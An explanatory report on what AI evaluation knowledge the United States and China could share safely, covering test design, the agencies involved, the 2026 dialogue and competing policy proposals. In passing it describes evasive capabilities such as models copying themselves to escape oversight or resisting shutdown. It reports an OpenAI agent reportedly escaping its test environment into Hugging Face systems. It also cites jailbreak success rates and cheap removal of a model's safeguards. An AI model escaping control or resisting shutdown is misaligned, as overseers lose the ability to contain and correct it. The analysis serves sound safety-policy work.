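# Which parts of AI evaluation knowledge the United States and China could share safely

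## What an AI evaluation consists of and who runs them in the United States and China

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. Developers run evaluations before they release a model. Governments run them to learn whether a model could help someone break into computer systems or make a biological weapon, or whether it could escape its operators' control. The United States and China both run evaluations, largely separately. In September 2026 their leaders agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks, and on November 10 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as ChinaTechNews reported in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

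"Best practices" in AI evaluation could mean a common vocabulary for risks, a formula for error bars, techniques that bring out a model's full hacking ability, a table of scores, or permission to test the other side's models. A rival government would learn almost nothing from some of these. Others might reveal how strong a country's offensive or dual-use AI is (capability disclosure), help the rival build more capable AI of that kind (proliferation), or reveal which dangers a government worries about most and where it thinks it is vulnerable (threat priorities). What the two countries could exchange at low risk therefore depends on what an evaluation consists of.

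### A worked example: hacking puzzles

Capture-the-flag competitions are computer security contests. The organizer builds a small program or website with a deliberate flaw and hides a string of text, the flag, that anyone who exploits the flaw can read. The puzzles are popular with evaluators because the target exists only for the game, so solving one harms nobody, and because a submitted flag is either right or wrong. Suppose a testing body wants to know how well a new model solves them. All figures in this example are invented.

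The evaluators first choose a risk to study, in this case that AI will let people of modest skill carry out serious intrusions. They then write a threat model, which describes who could cause the harm, by which steps, and where AI would help. Theirs describes a criminal who wants to get into a small firm's network but lacks the skill to find a flaw and write the code that exploits it. The puzzles test those two steps. They don't cover choosing a victim, staying unnoticed or collecting a ransom, so even a perfect score would only partly answer whether AI could enable such an attack.

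The team then assembles the tasks, 40 puzzles of varying difficulty. Each one needs a description, a sealed-off virtual computer that holds the vulnerable target, a flag, and a reference solution to prove that the puzzle is solvable. Old competition puzzles take little work to reuse, but their solutions are widely available online and the model may have trained on them. The team therefore writes some new puzzles and keeps them private as a held-out benchmark.

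A language model on its own only produces text, so the evaluators place it in a scaffold, software that lets it use tools and work in many steps. The scaffold gives the model the puzzle and a list of tools. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it inside the sealed computer and returns the output, and the model writes the next command. This repeats until the model submits a flag or uses up its allowance.

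First runs usually understate what a model can do. If the team sees in the logs that the model loses its place after long outputs, they may give it a file for notes. If the model gives up early, they may rewrite the prompt. If it refuses because the request looks like an attack, they may ask the developer for a version without that refusal. This work is called elicitation, which means getting a model to show its highest ability in a test through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training. Each of these changes can raise the score considerably, but only removing refusals and further training alter the model itself.

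The computing budget can change a result substantially. Evaluators cap the number of attempts, the amount of text the model may generate, the running time or the cost. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a puzzle on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Readers therefore need to know how many attempts a model had to interpret a claim that it "can solve" a puzzle.

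The scoring software only compares two strings, so careful evaluators also read a sample of the transcripts. A model may have found the flag in a file that someone left in the wrong place, or failed because the virtual computer crashed.

Then the team estimates uncertainty. Say the model made ten attempts at each of the 40 puzzles and succeeded in 55% of the 400 attempts. The model solves some puzzles nearly every time and others never, so ten attempts at one puzzle give much less information than single attempts at ten puzzles. To estimate how the model would do on puzzles of this type in general, the evaluators should therefore treat the puzzle as the unit. With a standard deviation of 0.40 between the puzzles' success rates, the standard error is 0.40 / √40, or 6.3 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from about 43% to 67%. Treating all 400 attempts as independent would give a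 standard error of √(0.55 × 0.45 / 400), about 2.5 points, and an interval from 50% to 60%, which is too narrow.

Finally, the team reports its results. It could publish one line (55%, plus or minus 12 points, ten attempts per puzzle), add results for each puzzle, or release the prompts, the scaffold and the full transcripts. A foreign reader would learn much more about the same test from some of these reports than from others.

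### The five layers

The example contains five kinds of knowledge, or layers, which a government could in principle share or withhold one at a time.

| Layer | What it covers | In the puzzle test |
|---|---|---|
| Risk categories and terms | Names, definitions and severity grades for dangers | "Cyber misuse"; what counts as a serious intrusion |
| Statistical and reporting method | How to sample tasks, compute uncertainty and write up a test | Treating the puzzle as the unit; stating the number of attempts |
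| Elicitation practice | Prompts, tools, computing budgets and further training that bring out a model's highest ability | The notes file; the rewritten prompt |
| Aggregate results | A score or rating summed over many tasks, without the tasks or the model's answers | 55%, plus or minus 12 points |
| Model access | What an evaluator may do with a model, from sending it questions to holding its weights, the trained numbers that make it up | The version without refusals |

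Some items are hard to place in this scheme. A threat model goes well beyond naming a risk category such as "cyber misuse", and a detailed account of which attacker could get into which network is close to a list of weak points. Transcripts belong with elicitation practice, because they record the prompts and tactics that worked. The basic software that starts the virtual computers and keeps the logs is mostly open source already, and sharing it reveals little unless it comes with a finely tuned scaffold.

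The layers also can't be fully separated. A score is hard to interpret without knowing the budget behind it, and stating the budget reveals something about how hard the evaluators pushed. But a statistician can explain why the puzzle should be the unit without revealing any puzzles, which is enough separation to make partial sharing conceivable.

### Who holds the knowledge in the United States

The US government's AI testing body is CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It is part of NIST, the national standards institute within the Commerce Department. It began in late 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the department renamed it in June 2025. CAISI works on measurement methods, tests American models under voluntary agreements with their developers, and has also tested Chinese models that anyone can download. It therefore has its own evaluation knowledge in the first four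 layers, but it does not own the American models it tests.

The security agencies hold most of the knowledge about threats. In November 2024 the Commerce Department set up a task force on AI testing that included the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's warheads, has worked with the developer Anthropic to test its models for nuclear risks. A civilian body cannot easily do such work alone, because judging whether a model's answer about weapons is dangerous requires people who know the relevant classified information.

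Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hold the models and their weights, along with much unpublished elicitation practice and many internal test results. The government relies on these companies. At the time of the Beijing summit in May 2026, Bessent said that officials were consulting with all three, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. An American delegation could hand over a glossary or a statistical guideline on its own authority, but any leading model it offered access to would belong to a company.

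Bessent's Treasury, which is not an AI testing body, leads the talks with China. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* (2026), Matt Sheehan analyzed the possible delegations after the May summit and judged that the American roles other than Bessent's were still unsettled.

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is the other government testing body relevant to this question. It is not part of the bilateral talks. It opened at about the same time as its American counterpart and has published a good part of its methods and software, which is one reason the United States and China both already have access to some evaluation knowledge.

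### Who holds it in China

The Chinese body whose name most resembles that of an AI safety institute is CnAISDA, the China AI Safety and Development Association. It is mainly a body for international engagement because of how it began. Sheehan recounts that in 2024, when the United States was preparing the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes, foreign contacts told China it would need its own institute to be considered for an invitation. Chinese experts concerned about safety pressed the government to create one, and parts of the bureaucracy competed to control it. Officials settled on an association of existing organizations, which launched at the Paris AI summit in 2025. It is formally outside the government, though Sheehan writes that he and others were told it comes under the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency.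 It is unclear whether CnAISDA has any power beyond that of its members.

Some of CnAISDA's members, however, do a lot of testing. Before CnAISDA existed, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, searched open sources for Chinese institutions that did similar work to the American and British AI safety institutes. Their paper, *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, recommends five and matches them to different topics. For evaluations it suggests CAICT, a think tank inside the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). CAICT's Fangsheng platform tests model outputs for gender bias, violent content and "public order and morality", and one of its benchmarks apparently checks whether a model appeals for rights of its own. For technical research the paper suggests Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed institution that runs OpenCompass, a widely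 used evaluation platform. The laboratory also built SALAD-Bench, a safety benchmark that covers help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The paper suggests TC260, a committee of the national standards body, for standards, and a Tsinghua University institute on AI governance and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence for international cooperation.

Binding rules come from a higher-level body, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet. The CAC requires developers to register their models and put them through tests before deployment. For most of the time this system has existed, the CAC's concern was "content security", the risk that a model would produce politically unwelcome text. According to Sheehan, the CAC and the bodies under it have taken up AI-enabled cyberattacks, the risks of AI agents and loss of human control in roughly the past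 two years. A CAC test report and a CAISI test report could therefore both be labelled "safety" and have little in common, which is one practical reason to start any exchange with definitions.

The Ministry of State Security, China's foreign intelligence service, takes part in testing related to cyber vulnerabilities. So in both countries, the agencies most closely connected to the hacking example include intelligence agencies.

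Responsibility for AI diplomacy in China is also split among several bodies. Sheehan considers the CAC the best counterpart for a conversation about testing and standards, perhaps as head of a working group, but unlikely to lead a delegation because it focuses on domestic matters and has little experience with foreign officials. The NDRC coordinates AI policy across the ministries under an undisclosed arrangement. The Ministry of Science and Technology advises the leadership on where the science is heading, and the foreign ministry's arms control department coordinates its AI affairs. Sheehan observes that the Chinese officials best placed to talk to Americans often lack real power, and that those who have it often lack the experience or the wish to talk. Sheehan presents parts of this account as informed speculation.

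Export rules also involve China's commerce and science ministries, which have proposed adding 23 AI-related technologies to the country's export-control catalogue but say that normal international exchange could continue (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). A Chinese institute that wanted to share a testing tool might have to ask whether the catalogue covers it.

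Neither country has one body clearly responsible for both evaluation and diplomacy. On October 8, 2026, for example, a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the new AI dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, referred the reporter to the responsible Chinese department without naming it, according to Wallstreetcn's news item on the briefing, *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*

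### The official talks, 2024 to 2026

Official talks between governments are called Track I, and unofficial talks between experts are called Track II. The first Track I meeting devoted to AI took place in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. According to Sheehan's list of participants, the foreign ministry's North America department led the Chinese delegation, which included officials from the science ministry, the industry ministry (MIIT), the NDRC, the CAC and the Communist Party's foreign affairs commission. The American delegation came from the National Security Council, the State Department and the Commerce Department. The CAC, MIIT and the Commerce Department all had testing bodies under them, but a regional diplomatic office led the Chinese side.

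The next step came two years later, when the two governments announced that they would start a dialogue on AI after President Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026. The visit was the first by an American president in nine years (Fudan University, 2026). The Daily Signal reported that Bessent believed there would be no such discussions if China were ahead in AI, and that he planned to put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into AI guardrails and then take them to the world. His plan is rather different from an exchange of testing methods between equals.

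China's commerce ministry said on September 24, 2026, that China and the United States had held their first dialogue on AI under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent, both economic officials, led it that month during an eighth round of trade talks in New York, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, which carried the state broadcaster's account of the ministry's briefing. The ministry did not describe what they said about AI.

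Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington followed within days. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported on September 26 that the two leaders had agreed to establish a dialogue on AI-related risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents. China's foreign ministry called the dialogue the China-U.S. AI Dialogue, while the White House called it the U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue and said that the leaders had chosen that term, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Public statements did not specify who would staff the incident channel, what would count as a reportable incident, or what either side should do after an alert.

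Expectations for the November dialogue also differed. In his speech of November 10, Bessent named the assessment of advanced models before deployment and human control over the technology. EconoTimes noted that China's public summary mentioned neither. The closest thing to a Chinese agenda came from Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster, which had spoken with people involved in the talks. Its post, published by Wallstreetcn as *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, listed first a joint discussion of how to classify and grade AI risks, including what counts as a major risk and which model behavior amounts to a serious loss of control. Rules for reporting incidents came second, and wider international participation third. In terms of the layers, the Chinese commentary started with risk categories and Bessent with testing methods. These starting points are compatible, since comparing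 tests for a "severe" risk requires some agreement on what is severe, but so far it is mainly the American side that has explicitly said it wants to exchange testing methods.

As of December 5, 2026, there is no public record that a separate November round took place, and neither government has published any result from one. The governments had still not announced a date on November 17. Trump and Xi met two days later at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Bessent had said beforehand that their meeting would advance the dialogue, so officials may count it as the round. If they do, it produced nothing specific on evaluation. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry's account says that Xi called for coordination to prevent AI security risks and Trump for cooperation on "super intelligence", but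 it describes no particular safety mechanism. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), an item from a news aggregator, says the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" but does not explain what these are.

The only concrete point to emerge was that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. Bessent said on November 20 that the leaders had agreed to this, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. In the same interview he said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. Four days later, Gilad Abiri's commentary in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the next dialogue as set for November and argued that the two countries should turn to what developers must do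 before releasing a powerful system. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

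## The view that sharing should depend on what each piece of knowledge reveals

Some researchers who study US-China AI talks think the two countries should decide case by case whether to share what they know about testing, based on what a rival could learn from each item. A government might then share a template for reporting test results but withhold the prompts that made a model good at hacking.

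Two texts develop this view in detail. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) covers unofficial dialogues between experts, and *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) covers joint technical work between governments, companies and universities. Both focus on the risks of sharing and largely leave aside the benefits, so a low rating in either means that an exchange would carry little risk, but doesn't show that it would be worthwhile.

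### What can leak in a conversation

Guest and Williams worry about proliferation and about governments unintentionally disclosing capabilities. Both concerns apply to AI with offensive or dual-use capabilities. Writing sophisticated code is dual-use, for example, because it helps both ordinary programmers and attackers. Sharing a new training technique risks proliferation because a rival can use it to build a better model. A test score doesn't help the rival do that, but it does disclose information, giving the rival a better idea of the capabilities it faces.

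Even a conversation entirely about safety can lead to proliferation. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common safety technique, trains a model to give the kinds of answers people prefer when they compare its responses. This makes the model less likely to misbehave and also more useful. An engineer who learned an improved version at a safety workshop could apply it to any model back home, including a military one. Guest and Williams fear that rivals would turn such gains into weapons or economic advantage. They also see a higher risk of accidents, because a closer race may tempt developers to cut corners and because more developers, any of whom might be careless, could build dangerous systems.

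Participants may reveal information deliberately, perhaps to build trust, or by accident. Someone who explains which research areas their country is investing in may give away what it can already do. Even a remark about good practice, such as mentioning that a developer has started red teaming (attacking its own model to look for weaknesses) for a particular danger, may lead listeners to conclude that the model could pose that danger. They may act on that conclusion even if it is wrong.

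Guest and Williams describe three ways in which disclosure can harm a country. First, a rival can plan around a known strength. If one country clearly leads in AI-enabled cyber defense, its rival might invest in more sophisticated attacks or compete by means other than cyber. Second, a rival can target a known weakness, such as unreliable AI in critical infrastructure. Third, a rival that is less uncertain about the other side's military AI may take bolder hostile actions. This third harm presumably falls mainly on a country whose AI turns out weaker than its rival had feared. A country that turns out stronger might gain from disclosure, and governments sometimes reveal capabilities on purpose, for example as part of arms control. Guest and Williams count only unwanted disclosures as harms. They put more weight on these security harms than on any effect on racing, which is unclear from formal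 models.

Their rule for keeping a discussion low-risk is to avoid non-public technical details of AI systems and non-public information about what those systems can do. This leaves many topics open. Participants can compare experience with risk assessments and outside audits, discuss regulation, look for "red lines" that no developer should cross, or consider how to keep dangerous AI from spreading to third countries. They can also discuss published research on how a catastrophe might happen.

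Guest and Williams also consider some technical safety work safe to share because it is unlikely to make models more useful. Their examples are methods for keeping several AI systems safe when they interact, stopping a system from seeking excessive influence, and detecting when a system behaves abnormally. But sharing a technique that depends on the details of a particular system could reveal something about that system.

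Guest and Williams acknowledge that the rule has a drawback. A discussion of AI accidents would often be more productive if participants could describe problems they had seen in unreleased models, but the rule excludes such descriptions.

### Why tests are harder to share than guidelines

Under this rule, some evaluations are easier to share than others. Guest and Williams distinguish tests for offensive capabilities, such as knowledge of how to build a biological weapon, from tests for evasive capabilities. Evasive capabilities would help a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, escape human oversight, for instance by copying itself to a server its developer does not control. Guest and Williams would share technical details about tests for evasive capabilities more readily than details about tests for offensive ones.

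Guest and Williams are concerned about elicitation, or drawing out a model's full abilities, because instructions for a thorough bioweapons test may also serve as instructions for making a model more dangerous. It is harder to imagine a government using a model's ability to escape all human control as a weapon against a rival. A government may also prefer a rival that can't measure its own offensive AI well, since a military finds it difficult to plan around a capability it can't measure. Guest and Williams make an exception for a rival that seems much more likely to cause an accident than to attack. They say helping such a rival with offensive tests could be good for one's own security, but they do not estimate how likely that situation is.

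Tests for evasive behavior carry some risk too. METR, a research organization that tests AI agents, has studied whether models can replicate themselves without help. Guest and Williams point out that such methods could help anyone build better agents. Some testing methods suit only certain model designs, so explaining them could reveal the design. Others matter only once a model reaches a certain level of capability, so knowing about them implies having such a model. Guest and Williams are most comfortable with sharing the rules around testing, such as how much access auditors should get and how to reward them for rigor.

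Bucknall and colleagues come to evaluations by a different route. They ask four questions about any area of cooperation:

- Would it advance the global frontier of AI capabilities, including harmful ones?
- Would it advance a rival's strategic capabilities relative to one's own?
- Would it expose sensitive information about other strategic technology?
- Would it give a partner an opening to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in jointly built software?

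They then rate four areas. Verification means checking claims about AI, such as how much computing power a training run used. Protocols are written procedures and standards. Infrastructure covers shared hardware and software for safety research, and evaluations are the tests themselves.

| Area | Advances the global frontier | Advances a rival | Exposes other sensitive information | Gives an opening for harm |
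|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

No rating is higher than "moderate". Bucknall and colleagues consider verification and protocols the easier areas, but say this is no reason to avoid the other two.

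Protocols are good candidates for sharing because they mostly contain what everyone already knows. If both countries can already calculate an error bar, agreeing on how to report it transfers no new skill. The main danger is political, since states and companies have used standard-setting to favor their own industries. Bucknall and colleagues add that Chinese misuse of these processes is uncommon.

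Evaluations rank among the harder areas for several reasons. Like Guest and Williams, Bucknall and colleagues are concerned about elicitation. Their example is the instruction to "think step by step", which improved models' performance on many tasks. Evaluators found it valuable, and developers later built it into some products. A good numerical test for a dangerous skill could also help someone develop that skill by showing whether each attempt had worked. Tests on cyberattacks or on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons require sensitive specialist knowledge. Joint testing may give the other side privileged access to models and testing systems.

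Bucknall and colleagues see much less risk in tests of whether a model produces false or biased content, and in the "science of evaluations", which studies what a test result can establish. Such theoretical work is unlikely to reveal much about current systems. They also suggest joint work on reliability, for example on how test questions in a model's training data inflate its scores.

General testing software is also low-risk, although it belongs to infrastructure, the area with the worst ratings in the table. Infrastructure also includes shared computing clusters, which a partner could misuse to train harmful models. Software frameworks such as Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute, and Singapore's Project Moonshot raise few such concerns. They can help two countries read each other's test results without showing either how to bring out a model's full capabilities. A government would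 be far too cautious if it applied the infrastructure rating to such software.

### What each scheme misses

Both texts describe governance and general methods as low-risk to share, and both recognize that different parts of evaluation carry different risks. But Guest and Williams separate offensive from evasive capabilities, while Bucknall and colleagues look at whether a test involves a sensitive field or a powerful elicitation technique. A test of whether an agent can work unaided for days could count as a test of evasive capabilities and still depend on techniques that would improve any agent.

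Evasive abilities have also become harder to separate from offensive ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists the abilities that could help AI systems undermine human control. Besides evading oversight, the list includes cyberattacks and AI research and development, two of the abilities a rival government would most want its own models to have. Tests of evasive abilities in general therefore no longer seem safe to share. Tests of narrower behavior, such as whether a model resists being shut down, remain better candidates.

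Applying the schemes to a plain test score, such as the invented 55% plus or minus 12 points on the hacking puzzles, reveals a larger gap. Sharing that score would not advance the frontier, teach a rival anything about building models, expose secrets about other technology or give anybody access to a system, so it would probably rate "minimal" on all four of Bucknall and colleagues' questions. Yet if the score came from an unreleased model, sharing it would be a clear case of what Guest and Williams call capability disclosure. None of the four questions directly covers how much a rival would learn about the strength of a country's AI.

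Guest and Williams consider only what people say in a meeting. They leave out espionage against participants, and tampering with shared software doesn't arise in their setting. A government screening a proposed exchange would need both lists.

### A fifth test: threat priorities

Even with both lists, a government could overlook that the material it shares reveals its threat priorities. Suppose a testing body gives its foreign counterpart the titles of 200 test tasks, without the tasks, the prompts or any scores, and 120 of the titles concern the control systems of water plants. The titles would suggest that the country's analysts consider its water plants exposed, even though they would not help anyone build a stronger model or work out how good existing models are.

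Both texts touch on this, but neither makes it a separate test. Guest and Williams warn that participants who stress AI-designed bioweapons may lead others to believe that capabilities in this area have grown. They treat the emphasis as a sign of what a country's AI can do, but it is equally a sign of what the country fears. Bucknall and colleagues note that estimating how AI-enabled cyberattacks could affect a country's digital infrastructure may require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure, which few governments would give a rival. They class this as exposing other sensitive information. But a government can reveal a fear without sharing such details, so the question deserves separate attention.

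Jeannette Chu, once the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, said in July 2026 that AI talks with China offer a view of where the country is heading and where it is failing. She argued that by shutting itself out, the United States would lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it" (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Chu meant this as a reason to keep talking, but Chinese officials can make the same calculation about what Americans reveal.

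Broad concerns about AI are rarely secret. *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 40 policy and company documents from the two countries to find the topics that concern both. Anyone can read such documents, so an official who names cyber misuse as a risk reveals almost nothing. A ranking of risks, a budget or a list of specific targets would reveal much more.

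Talks are also partly meant to disclose some priorities. Guest and Williams want each side to know that the other shares its concerns, because a government that thinks its rival is unaware of a danger may expect it to act recklessly. Each side should reveal the concern without revealing the weak spot behind it. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the two governments discussed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. In such a system, a common definition of an incident would count as a protocol, the safest category in the table, but an actual alert could reveal to a rival which system had failed and how.

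### Judgment, combinations and time

The ratings are less solid than they look in a table. Bucknall and colleagues give a reason for each rating, but they measure nothing and don't define where "minimal" ends and "moderate" begins. They also don't claim that their four risks cover everything.

Readers can draw different conclusions from the same analysis. The Singapore document (Casper and colleagues), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, cites Bucknall and colleagues for the idea that some safety research is an "area of mutual interest" even for competitors, and compares this research to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share. It includes risk evaluations among the areas suitable for cooperation and calls better tests of dangerous capabilities a shared global interest. Bucknall and colleagues had placed evaluations among the harder areas for cooperation, with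 dangerous capabilities as the most sensitive part. The Singapore document's writers knew of these ratings, since Bucknall contributed to it and Mindermann, one of its lead writers, co-authored the earlier paper. The Singapore document mostly discusses what everyone would gain from better tests, and it sets aside sensitive intellectual property in a single phrase.

Experts' ratings also vary with their professional background. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel asked seven former US officials with experience of official talks with China, and six people involved in Track II or AI safety work, to rate the feasibility and value of twelve possible topics. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of productive dialogue: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The other group was more optimistic on almost every topic. The sample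 was very small, with all thirteen people found through one former diplomat's contacts and referrals, and Kimmel did not ask what sharing would reveal. Still, if experts differ this much about feasibility, one team's ratings of secrecy should not settle what is safe to share.

In the poll, threats from chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons ranked near the top for feasibility and value combined, but Bucknall and colleagues consider evaluations in these fields sensitive. Governments can still discuss how to keep terrorists from getting AI help with these weapons without exchanging tests, though they would have to leave out the details that would make the discussion most useful.

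Rating items one at a time can also miss what individually harmless items reveal together. Suppose a government explains that it calculates margins of error as in the hacking-puzzle test, and later publishes scores with margins of 12 points for cyber and 4 points for biology, without the number of tasks. The margin shrinks with the square root of that number. If success rates vary about equally between tasks in both tests, a reader can work out that the biology test has (12 / 4)² = 9 times as many tasks. Neither the method nor the scores would reveal this alone. The difference may mean that the government worries more about biology, or only that biology questions are cheaper to write. Using the same number of tasks in every field would remove the clue, but whoever approves the scores would see the need for this only if they knew what colleagues had already shared.

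Timing can be just as revealing. Guest and Williams observe that if a developer suddenly tightens its safeguards, it may appear to believe its models have become much more dangerous. A description of its safeguards could be harmless one year and an updated description informative the next, because a listener can compare the two.

The sensitivity of a piece of knowledge also changes as the technology does. Bucknall and colleagues note that precautions adequate for AI research in the early 2000s, or for nuclear research before governments treated it as a security matter, may not be adequate later. Cyber testing is a recent example. Chow reported that concern rose in both Washington and Beijing after Anthropic released Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyberattack capabilities, in April 2026. Advice on eliciting a model's hacking skills is more useful to a rival with a model that strong than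 it would have been in 2024.

Some knowledge becomes less sensitive over time. Telling a model to "think step by step" was once a useful discovery but is now common knowledge, so withholding it would protect nothing. A sensitivity rating therefore needs to be dated and to account for what the rival already knows. Sharing too much is also harder to correct than sharing too little, because a government can release a technique later but can't take back one it has shared.

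## The case for exchanging testing methods widely and the case for holding back

Few people who argue publicly about these talks go through testing knowledge item by item, as Guest and Williams or Bucknall and colleagues do. Most start from a broader judgment about whether their own country is safer when its rival tests its models well. Supporters of exchange think it is, because a dangerous model from either country can hurt people in the other. Skeptics answer that much of the knowledge that helps a rival test models also helps it build them.

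### Why a country might want its rival to test well

Someone in a third country can use a Chinese model to attack an American hospital without Beijing knowing. Knight and Singer (2026), in *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, base their case on this kind of harm. They cite US government tests in which common tricks for getting around safety controls drew harmful answers from a DeepSeek model 94% of the time, compared with 8% for comparable American models. Most leading Chinese models are also open-weight, so anyone can download and run them, and nobody can recall them.

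Some of the best recent evidence for this worry comes from politicians who deeply distrust Chinese AI. In November 2026, the chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published an investigation of Chinese models in the American economy. They wrote that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. They said removing the Zhipu model's safeguards would cost a few thousand dollars. They also described break-ins at several large South Korean banks, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

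American models can cause trouble abroad too. According to a commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies center in Beijing, an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during testing into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. An open-source model from Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, helped contain it. The danger came from the test itself, so China has a direct interest in how well American evaluators seal off their test environments.

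Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls his version of the argument "AI safety in parallel". Each government would reduce risks because its own security requires it, whatever the other does, and the two would swap information on emerging threats and on ways to detect dangerous capabilities. Sheehan expects this to make models in both countries safer and to give each government some knowledge of the other's precautions. Without that knowledge, leaders will assume that the other side has dropped safety to win the race, and may be tempted to do the same.

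Sheehan concedes that working out how to test for a capability can come close to working out how to build it. He proposes sharing techniques that improve safety far more than capability. If a technique would make a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, he writes, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it.

As a rough calculation, suppose that "25% safer" in this example means a country expects 25% less harm from accidents with its rival's models and from their misuse by third parties, and that "2% more capable" means it expects 2% more harm from the rival's deliberate use of AI against it. Sharing then reduces total expected harm unless the deliberate harm is at least 12.5 times (25% divided by 2%) as large as the harm from accidents and misuse. If the technique makes the rival's models 10% more capable, the limit drops to 2.5 times. Two people could therefore agree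 about the technique but disagree about sharing it, because one worries mostly about accidents and the other about war. The calculation also assumes that harm is proportional to capability, which may be badly wrong in cyber conflict, where a small advantage can determine whether an attack works at all. Sheehan doesn't explain how anyone would measure the two percentages. If direct technical exchange looks too risky, he would have the two countries discuss general approaches to testing instead.

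Knight and Singer would share how to run a test but withhold its contents. The two countries could discuss how to set up red teams and how to test models inside applications that write code or browse the web. They could also discuss laboratory studies that measure whether AI guidance helps people of varying skill do dangerous work faster or more accurately than they could with published literature. Useful topics include lab security and how to choose harmless substitutes for dangerous materials. Knight and Singer would withhold the methods experts use to get help from the model, the tactics that make models misbehave, and the biological or chemical knowledge that marks the threshold of danger. They would allow discussion of safeguards outside the model, such as content filters, but not of anything that requires access to its inner workings.

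Sharing methods while protecting specific tactics is difficult. Knight and Singer would share, for example, how to use language models in place of human experts to attack other models. An account detailed enough to be useful would probably contain some of the tactics they want to protect.

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) are more permissive in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a proposal published by the Brookings Institution. They would let each side share its approaches and tools for a short list of risks: cyberattacks, biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and reliability failures that could cripple critical infrastructure. They name testing protocols and red teaming as a key area for exchange, and also include techniques for keeping models under control. They would keep chip controls, pressure on China to give up open-source models, and Chinese access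 to American models off the agenda. But they don't say which testing tools would be too revealing to share, so an official who adopted their plan would still need a screening test like those in the previous section.

The proposal also deliberately avoids negotiation, and neither side would make its precautions conditional on the other's. MacCarthy and Schonander model it on the 2024 statement in which Biden and Xi both affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments negotiated when and how to announce the policy, but each had its own reasons for it.

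All these plans work only if Chinese evaluators learn a better method and use it, the test finds something, and a developer or regulator acts on the result. An exchange helps only with the first step. Zhang Linghan, who directs an AI governance institute at China University of Political Science and Law, said in an interview that Chinese rules for frontier AI do not require regular red teaming. The rules rely mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and timely reports to the government, according to the summary in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. This could mean that a better method would fill a gap, or that it would go unused.

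### What Chinese scholars propose and what Beijing would protect

One of the more detailed Chinese proposals comes from Cai Cuihong, a professor of American studies at Fudan University, who wrote in China Daily on the second day of the May summit. *Shared safety responsibility* (Cai, 2026) lists risk classification, incident reporting, model-evaluation methods, red teaming, deepfake detection and tracing content to its source as subjects on which the two governments could exchange views. China could support common formats for evaluations and shared terms for risks.

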